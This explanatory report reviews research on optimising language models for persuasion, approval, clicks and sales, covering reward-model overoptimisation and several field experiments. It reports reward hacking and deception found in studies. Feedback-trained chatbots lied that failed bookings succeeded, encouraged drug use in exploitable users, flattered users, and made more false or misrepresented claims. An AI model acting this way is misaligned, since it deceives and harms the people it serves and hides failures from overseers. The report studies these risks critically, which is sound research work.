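One possible cause is a rare trick. Suppose that one message in 1,000 shames listeners so effectively that it always gets the highest score, but it offends them enough that gifts fall 5 pp below average. All the other messages follow the small model, with σ = 2 pp and ρ = 0.5. The expected gain is then

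(chance that no candidate uses the trick) × m(n) − (chance that at least one does) × 5 pp

since ρ × σ is 1 pp.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the trick wins | Gain if the trick didn't exist | Gain with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 1.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 50 | 5% | 2.2 pp | 1.9 pp |
| 200 | 18% | 2.7 pp | 1.3 pp |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 pp | −2.0 pp |

Gifts rise and then fall, even though the winning message's score keeps rising. A developer who checked the signal against real gifts on 100 random messages would have a 90% chance of never seeing the trick and would conclude that ρ was a steady 0.5. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, because the algorithm makes the trick more likely each time it earns a high reward.

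The trick does so much damage because it makes a few errors enormous while most remain modest. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and show that long-tailed errors like these favour the strong form. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every text does no damage.

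Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward under best-of-n selection changes direction at most once as n grows. It can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a developer who finds that gifts have peaked can stop increasing n, because a larger n will only reduce them.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some ordinary starting model. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the starting model.

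One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times, because in normal traffic journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. Drivers stuck on the slip roads had extremely long journey times. Human drivers almost never park on a slip road, so this problem doesn't show up in data on normal driving.

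### Reward models pushed too far

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of responses, optimised texts against the small models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

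For best-of-n selection, a simple formula described the true reward:

gain in true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected texts have moved from the model's usual output. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.25 for 12 candidates and 2.4 for 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The α term is the steady gain that the small model predicts, and the β term is the growing loss as the reward model becomes less reliable. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

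Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the loss. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger text-writing model didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one, but the researchers tested only two sizes, and the larger had just 6 billion parameters. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

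*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. The paper's theory also implies that the amount of data limits how much optimisation is useful, so a developer with few comparisons should stop early.

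Their results support the small model too. They conclude that optimising a reward is much like using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve.

Both experiments use the large reward model's scores as the ground truth, so they measure only how far a reward model departs from the signal it was trained on. Training on stated intentions adds a second source of error, because intentions differ from gifts. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with intentions, and intentions have a correlation of 0.5 with gifts. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the scores have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with gifts, and the best of 12 messages gains 1.3 pp instead of 1.6. A reward model trained on gifts avoids the error from using intentions but can still score messages inaccurately if they are unlike those in its data.

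Other experiments have found similar failures on tasks with right and wrong answers, where the true reward is easy to check. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-n selection on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Penalising candidates that were unusual for the reward model prevented the decline, though such a penalty could also rule out a message that is unusual because it is good.

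*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a worse failure in a model trained to answer legal questions. The model's reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer and had more citations and legal jargon. The reward had almost no correlation with correct answers throughout training, and accuracy was already falling in the first tenth. This looks like Khalaf and colleagues' case in which optimisation does harm from the start.

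*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between texts, without a separate reward model. Smaller models were especially likely to rely on simple features such as length.

The usual safeguard is to penalise movement away from the original model. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment, the original model had a true reward of 16.4. Optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced this to 9.2. The standard KL penalty gave 16.8, and a penalty that grows much faster for very unlikely text gave 16.9, so both prevented the damage but gained little over the original model. According to their theory, the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.6 for a signal with ρ = 0.8 and 0.87 for one with ρ = 0.5. Gao and colleagues found that a KL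 penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Developers can also collect new judgements on the texts that the optimised model writes and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. It also reports that reward models which reason before giving a verdict beat simpler ones on standard validation tests, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed once developers optimised against them. A developer who wants to know whether stated intentions still predict gifts therefore has to check the messages that the optimiser chooses, as well as the ordinary ones it started from.

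## What do models learn when they are rewarded for what people say?

Researchers and companies have trained language models on reported changes of opinion, on the stated choices of simulated shoppers and voters, and on users' approval. The training usually increased these signals, though sometimes by very little, and often had side effects such as more false claims.

### Rewarding changes of opinion

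Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments, which tested political persuasion on 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 models and 707 issues. They tried two ways of making the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 more persuasive. They used best-of-n selection with their reward model, which they had fitted to 56,283 conversations, and they trained the models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. They also tried best-of-n selection on leading commercial models, most of which they couldn't fine-tune.

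| Model and method | Effect on opinions without it | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, best of 12 replies | 7.3 pp | +2.32 pp |
| Llama 3.1, imitation | 7.3 pp | +0.26 pp (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, best of 12 replies | 9.8 pp (average for all commercial models) | −0.08 pp (not significant) |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, best of 20 replies | 9.8 pp (same average) | +0.80 pp |

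Llama's gain from the reward model was about a third of its original effect. For comparison, using ten times as much computing power in initial training added about 1.83 pp to similar open models. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with enough conversation data could therefore get similar results from a model that runs on a laptop.

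The commercial models gained only 0.63 pp on average across the two experiments. The researchers suggest that these models' replies to the same prompt are so alike that the reward model's choice among them matters little. If the formula for best-of-n selection applies to whole conversations, ρ × σ was about 1.4 pp for Llama but only 0.4 pp for the commercial models in the last experiment. Less variety (a lower σ) seems a more likely explanation for the difference than worse predictions (a lower ρ), because the reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o and so should have scored GPT-4o's replies at least as accurately as Llama's.

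The gains might have been larger if the candidates had used different strategies. All the candidates for a given reply followed the same instructions, such as to tell a story or give facts, so the reward model could pick the best of 12 stories but couldn't choose a factual reply instead.

Imitation may have failed because many of the most persuasive conversations probably had listeners who were easy to persuade, just as many of the conversations with the largest gifts had generous listeners. Best-of-n selection largely avoids this problem because all 12 candidates are replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

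Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues from this model, GPT-4 or a neutral source. The first stage used conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model refusing to write persuasive text. The second trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, which increased its effect on opinions by d = 0.30. The third trained it to prefer arguments that had changed readers' opinions more over those that had changed them less, and made no detectable difference (d = 0.03).

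However, the second stage seems to have used the arguments regardless of how well they had worked. Only the third stage rewarded reported changes of opinion, so the study is better read as a second case in which training on such reports added nothing. The third stage also reused the arguments from the second, which left less to learn. The study is weak evidence either way, because it wasn't preregistered and its finding that GPT-4's personalised arguments did no better than neutral text is hard to reconcile with the other experiments.

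A reward based on opinions at the end of a conversation also treats changes that soon fade the same as changes that last. In the political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with expert human persuaders, they contacted listeners again after a median of ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. If some replies change opinions for longer than others, this kind of reward model cannot learn which ones.

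### More claims, and more false ones

A reward model outputs only a number, so researchers have to examine the replies it selects to learn what it rewards. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the political conversations, and a version with web search to rate the accuracy of each. On a sample of messages, the search version's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

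When the reward model chose its replies, Llama made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation, by contrast, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points and barely changed persuasion.

The number of claims also helps explain which instructions worked best. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 pp of opinion change.

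At that rate, though, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 pp of Llama's 2.32 pp gain. The rate may be higher for Llama than for the other models, but the reward model was probably also selecting for something the experiments don't identify, perhaps arguments more relevant to what the listener had just said.

The accuracy problem became much worse when the researchers combined the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the two rows above them.

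| | Average version | Most persuasive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinions | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |

The most persuasive versions were about 1.7 times as persuasive as the average version and made about 7.5 times as many false claims. They also made more than three times as many true claims, so their listeners may not have ended up worse informed, depending on which claims they remembered.

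The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those that made more false ones were also no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model making a great many claims may run out of reliable facts and resort to weaker material. On this account, rewarding a model for changing opinions encourages it to make more claims, and the false ones are a side effect.

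Ordinary commercial training can also make a model more persuasive and less accurate. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. This drop in accuracy was far larger than the one the reward model caused in Llama. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training to show which part was responsible.

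Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison with human experts found an even closer link between claims and persuasion. Across 13 groups of persuaders, including ordinary people, champion debaters and AI models, the number of checkable claims per conversation (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variance in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%. If false claims did nothing to persuade people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

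Comparing the thirteen groups can't establish that claims cause persuasion, because the groups differed in many other ways. One experiment provides stronger evidence. Researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as a debater's, sent at about the speed a debater types. Its claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But the shorter, slower messages may have reduced persuasion in ways other than by reducing the number of claims.

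The debaters provide another partial test of the theory. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could have been chance. This small rise is compatible with the theory. If going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 pp, and equal percentage increases in claims add equal amounts of persuasiveness, then 54% more claims should add about 1.6 pp, which is well within the study's margin of error (−0.5 to 2.5 pp).

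More claims could persuade more people for several reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. Training on listeners' reports therefore does almost nothing to reward accuracy, and collecting more of those reports wouldn't help. A charity that wanted its chatbot to quote correct figures would have to check the figures itself.

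Rewarding a model for changing opinions can fail if the developer's real goal is action. In the petition experiments, facts about the issue changed opinions the most but had the least effect on signatures.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and listeners

Listener time costs about £2 per conversation, so 56,283 conversations would cost more than £110,000. Using another language model to simulate the audience is cheaper. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* to train two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts.

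GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters from a dataset of fictional biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages, commented on them, and said which product they would buy, which candidate they would vote for or which post they would like. Shoppers had to choose one of the two products, so a "sale" in this study means that a simulated person said they would buy one product rather than the other.

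El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does this and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. They then matched each trained model against its untrained version on new products, candidates and news stories, and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems.

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs, as do its election figures. The table groups results by training run. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%. The last two columns show the percentage of messages with misrepresentation (for sales) or with figures that weren't in the source material (for elections and social media).

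| Task | Model and training | Gain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 pp | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 pp | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 pp | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.93 pp | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 pp | 5.70% | 6.97% |
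| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 pp | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 pp | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.87 pp | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 pp | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 pp | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 pp | 7.78% | 6.64% |
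| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.43 pp | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Most of the problems became more common. Populist language in campaign speeches, which El and Zou also count as a harm, rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points from about 25%. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay true to the source material. In one example, the text feedback version of a pitch for a watch case described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

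The results for sales are weaker than the abstract suggests. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate. The rise in misrepresentation was also not clearly tied to better sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning, while its sales hardly changed.

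Invented figures became less common in Llama's social media posts as the posts became more popular. This may be because Llama had started with far more invented figures than Qwen, so it had more room to improve.

El and Zou repeated everything with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation was 18% higher than in the untrained models, and populist language was 19% higher. For Llama with text feedback, misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and this time it rose in all three runs of the check. But invented figures in campaign speeches didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the evidence is fairly good that training on audience choices makes sales pitches more misleading and speeches more populist. The other harms depend on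 who is in the audience.

El and Zou also tested whether the gains carried over to real people. Participants chose which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated shoppers. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people and 49 products, so the result is less certain than the significance test implies.

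This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use simulated audiences as a cheap substitute for surveys. It isn't evidence about sales, because the participants answered a hypothetical question and bought nothing. Someone who reads only two pitches also can't tell that the silicone in one of them is made up, whereas a real customer would find out when the parcel arrived.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning against a simulated listener instead. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to argue for a claim, rewarding it when a larger Llama moved towards agreement on a seven-point scale. They then tested the trained model on two listener models not used in training. The table shows the average movement after three rounds of argument, for one of their two training algorithms.

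| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the listener in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The training helped with all three listeners, so the model had not just learned the quirks of one of them. But the choice of listener affected the results far more than the training did. The untrained model moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. To predict people's reactions, a developer would need to know which of these listeners people resemble, and for which arguments.

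Cheng and You had 45 people read 149 of the conversations, and they judged the simulated listener's reactions to be mostly reasonable. That doesn't prove that a person would react in the same way. Cheng and You also cite earlier work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness didn't match human judgements well. As in the human experiments, the models mostly relied on evidence, credibility and the consequences of the proposal, which are all ways of giving information.

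### Rewarding approval

Companies that run chatbots also collect users' approval of individual replies, which is a free stated signal. In 2025, Meta described training a reward model to predict when a user would give a reply a "love" reaction. Optimising for these reactions alongside helpfulness and safety increased love reactions by 28% in a live test, but Meta also reported that the models began to exploit the signal and that the company had to balance the objectives carefully.

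In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and it began to withdraw the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and early users had liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

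A persuasive chatbot rewarded for listeners' own answers has the same incentive as one rewarded for approval, although approval and persuasion are different. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful ways to win approval.

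In one situation, the chatbot tried to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. They rewarded it for encouraging them, so the model learned to do that. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

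Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them to take drugs, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

Overall figures would hardly reveal such a pattern. If encouragement raised the approval rate from 40% to 90% among the 2% of users who respond to it, average approval would rise by only 1 percentage point, which would look like a small, welcome improvement. A charity's chatbot trained on stated intentions could similarly learn to pressure the few people who find it hardest to say no.

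A paid judge is harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the judge who will rate its text. It can learn tricks that work on judges in general, but not ones aimed at an individual. Rewards based on attitude change or stated intentions lack this protection, because the listener is also the judge.

So far, though, knowing about the listener has helped little with political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models and reward models people's initial opinions, their reasons for holding them, and personal details such as age and party. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. The simulated users may have been much easier to tell apart than real people, and much more responsive to tailored treatment.

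The main limitation of the work by Williams and colleagues is that they wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad behaviour. They also describe one of their four situations as unrealistic. The experiments show that a model trained on user feedback will learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, even with a fairly simple training algorithm. They don't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

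The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who gives up on a booking never learns that it failed, and GPT-4o-mini was less likely to classify this discouragement as harmful.

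Standard tests missed most of the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and their scores did not differ at all when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. To catch the harmful behaviour, an evaluator would have to test the model on conversations like those in its training, including ones with the few users it had learned to treat differently.

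## What do models learn when they are rewarded for what people do?

Companies have rewarded language models for clicks, sales and long conversations. This usually increased the rewarded behaviour, but that behaviour was often only a step towards what the company wanted, such as a purchase or a returning customer.

### Training on clicks

Facebook advertisers can have a language model suggest rewrites of their advertisements. They can edit the suggestions and run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. The first models imitated rewrites by a larger model and, later, by contractors. Jiang and colleagues trained their successor, AdLlama, on clicks.

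Their data came from an older tool that let advertisers enter several texts of their own for one advertisement. They kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, each differing only in the body text. After fitting a reward model to these pairs, they used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to

maximise: average of [r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)]

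Here x is the advertiser's original text and y is the model's rewrite.

| Term | What it measures | Its effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| r(x, y) | The reward model's score for the rewrite | Favours texts that should get more clicks |
| β × KL | How far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's | Discourages odd text that exploits the reward model |
| α × length(y) | The number of tokens (words or parts of words) | Discourages padding |

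Suppose α is 0.01. One rewrite scores 1.0 and has 40 tokens, and another scores 1.2 and has 80. Ignoring the KL term, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so training favours the shorter one, even though the reward model gives the longer one a 55% chance of getting the higher click-through rate.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner only about 57% of the time. If scores and click-through rates follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between differences in score and differences in click-through rate. Noise in the clicks explains some of the model's errors. A text with a 3% click-through rate and 2,000 views gets 60 clicks on average, give or take about 8, so the better of two similar texts often loses by chance.

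The reward rose reliably during training, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues chose which version to release using a small set of human judgements and a second reward model fitted to different data. So even a model trained on clicks needed some stated signals to keep its text readable.

In early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the newer imitation model. Over ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the relative increase.

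Better writing may not explain the whole effect, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which gave the delivery system more to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. But they used clicks as a proxy for purchases and report no purchase data, so the test can't show whether the extra clicks led to extra sales. They also don't report whether the texts were accurate or whether anyone complained about them.

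Suppose that 5% of the people who clicked on the old texts bought something. The old texts get 3,100 clicks per 100,000 views, which would lead to 155 purchases. The new texts get 3,300 clicks from the same number of views, so they would sell more only if over 4.7% of those people buy. A text that leaves out the price, for example, might attract many people who leave as soon as they see the price.

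### When two texts reach different people

Clicks can also mislead a reward model about which text people prefer. Meta chooses which advertisement to show someone by running an auction that weighs each advertiser's bid and a prediction of how that person will respond. Two texts in the same test can therefore reach different audiences, which marketing researchers call divergent delivery.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how often this happens. Four of the five authors work for Meta, which gave the team access to data that outsiders can't see. They compared the audiences in each test on 86 features, such as age and predicted interests, and counted differences of more than 0.2 standard deviations.

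| Type of test | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Advertisement against no advertisement (3,204 tests) | 0.16% |
| Advertisement against advertisement (181,890 tests) | 22% |
| The same, with matching settings, aiming for conversions | 14.4% |
| The same, with matching settings, aiming for awareness | 5.07% |

A difference of 0.2 can produce an apparent gain as large as AdLlama's even when the wording has no effect. Suppose that keen users click on 4% of the advertisements they see and other users on 2%, whatever the text. If 60% of text A's audience is keen and 50% of text B's is, which is a difference of about 0.2, A gets a click-through rate of 3.2% and B gets 3.0%. A's rate is 6.7% higher, which matches AdLlama's gain.

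The older tool that supplied AdLlama's training pairs also optimised delivery automatically. AdLlama's reward model may therefore have learned partly which texts get shown to people who click often. This doesn't invalidate the final test, because Meta assigned advertisers at random, but the 6.7% combines the effect of the text with the effect of who saw it.

Burtch and colleagues argue that advertisers usually want to know this combined effect because they will use the same delivery system afterwards. For a developer who wants to learn what persuades people, the combined effect is a source of error, and the findings may not apply to a chatbot on another website.

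Careful settings can reduce the problem. Burtch and colleagues recommend optimising both advertisements for reach (showing them to as many people as possible) and giving them identical budgets, bids, schedules and placements. They found only three recent tests that met their strictest criteria, and none had a difference above 0.2. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field study of social media comments, also optimised its campaign for reach instead of engagement.

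Conversion campaigns are the best source of purchase data but produce less balanced audiences than awareness campaigns. A charity with a chatbot on its own website can avoid the problem by randomly assigning visitors itself.

### Training on sales

Some newer systems do learn from sales. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, describe a GPT-4o sales agent for 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site. The model's parameters don't change. Instead, the agent keeps a playbook of up to 50 selling strategies, and after each conversation a language model judges whether the strategy caused the outcome. If it did, the outcome counts towards

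confidence in a strategy = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes and failures)

A strategy with eight successes and two failures gets 9/12, or 75%. The agent promotes strategies with enough evidence and high confidence, and retires those that keep failing.

In a live test with over 30,000 merchants per group, this agent made 15.8% more sales than GPT-4o with a simple prompt. A version whose playbook stayed fixed made 9.6% more, so learning from outcomes seems to have helped. Two of the six original strategies were promoted: mentioning earlier conversations to returning merchants, and offering a trial when a merchant hesitated.

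However, confidence measures a strategy's success rate, not its treatment effect. Merchants who agree to talk again are probably more interested than average, so a strategy for returning merchants would have a high success rate even if it had no effect. The language model is meant to deal with this by judging what caused each outcome, but there is no control group to check its judgements against.

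The same test shows that results for an early step towards a sale can differ from results for the sale itself. Zhang and colleagues recorded how many merchants reached "high-intent" status as well as how many bought. The table shows changes relative to the simple prompt. Reflexion and ExpeL are earlier methods for learning from experience.

| Version | Sales | High-intent merchants |
|---|---|---|
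| Full system | +15.8% | +35.8% |
| No learning across merchants | +12.6% | +22.3% |
| No memory of each merchant | +10.1% | +34.5% |
| Fixed playbook | +9.6% | +18.7% |
| Reflexion | +9.6% | +27.9% |
| ExpeL | +1.1% | +9.2% |

Both measures rank the same versions best and worst, but they order the four in between differently. The version without memory got nearly as many merchants to high-intent status as the full system, but its gain in sales was about a third smaller. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the pattern resembles the one for stated measures, which seem better at detecting large differences between persuaders than at ranking similar ones.

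Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a bigger test, which used a sales chatbot called Javo. Javo was trained on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in real conversations. The preferred message in each pair came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Javo's reward therefore combined behavioural and stated signals.

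Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no chatbot, a GPT-5.2 chatbot or Javo. On 20 of the sites, visitors could also be assigned to human staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot. Among visitors who chatted, its conversion rate was 21.6% higher than GPT-5.2's and about the same as the human staff's. The table shows how the three kinds of seller behaved.

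| Share of conversations in which the seller | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending anything | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied a recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |

Javo's largest lead over human staff was in proposing a next step, such as adding an item to the basket.

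Returns, cancellations and complaints were about as common with Javo as with no chatbot, and auditors found unsupported claims in only 0.15% of its messages. But its training also included 34,000 examples of keeping to the shop's catalogue and policies. A version trained without these examples scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 against 7.01 out of 10) but much lower on a test of following shop policy (58% against 73%). Before any sales training, the model scored 65% on the policy test. Training for sales alone seems to have made the model worse at following rules, and the extra examples more than reversed that decline.

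These results should be treated with caution, because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports neither study registration nor independent statistical review. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot, but 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2. This implies that GPT-5.2 reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

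Only about 8% of visitors chatted, and the two chatbots looked identical to those who didn't, so the whole 16.9% must come from the visitors who chatted. If Javo's customers placed orders of similar size, those visitors would have to account for about 78% of revenue (16.9/21.6), which seems implausibly high.

### What transcripts leave out

To reward a chatbot for sales, a developer has to link each conversation to a record of what the customer did. Only 17.4% of the conversations in Javo's training data had such a record.

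Without one, a transcript rarely shows the outcome. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 conversations in which people asked an AI assistant for help with a purchase, most often accommodation. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. The customer wrote again about the same purchase in only 18, and none of those customers said they had bought something or given up. One rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance, but may well have booked somewhere else.

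The share of these people who went on to buy could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. The sample is small and came from the author's company, and a single AI assistant labelled it without human checks, so it can't show how often customers in general report purchases.

Surveys don't fill the gap either. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5% of American adults who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. Suppose every shopping conversation has the same independent chance of leading to a purchase. That chance would have to be about 4% to produce the survey's figure if each person had 20 such conversations, or about 16% if each had five.

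If a developer can't see purchases and counts every conversation that ends without one as a failure, they would penalise a chatbot whose answer was so useful that the customer left to buy the product. They could instead reward something visible in the chat, such as a stated intention ("I'll take it") or the person continuing to talk.

### Engagement and retention

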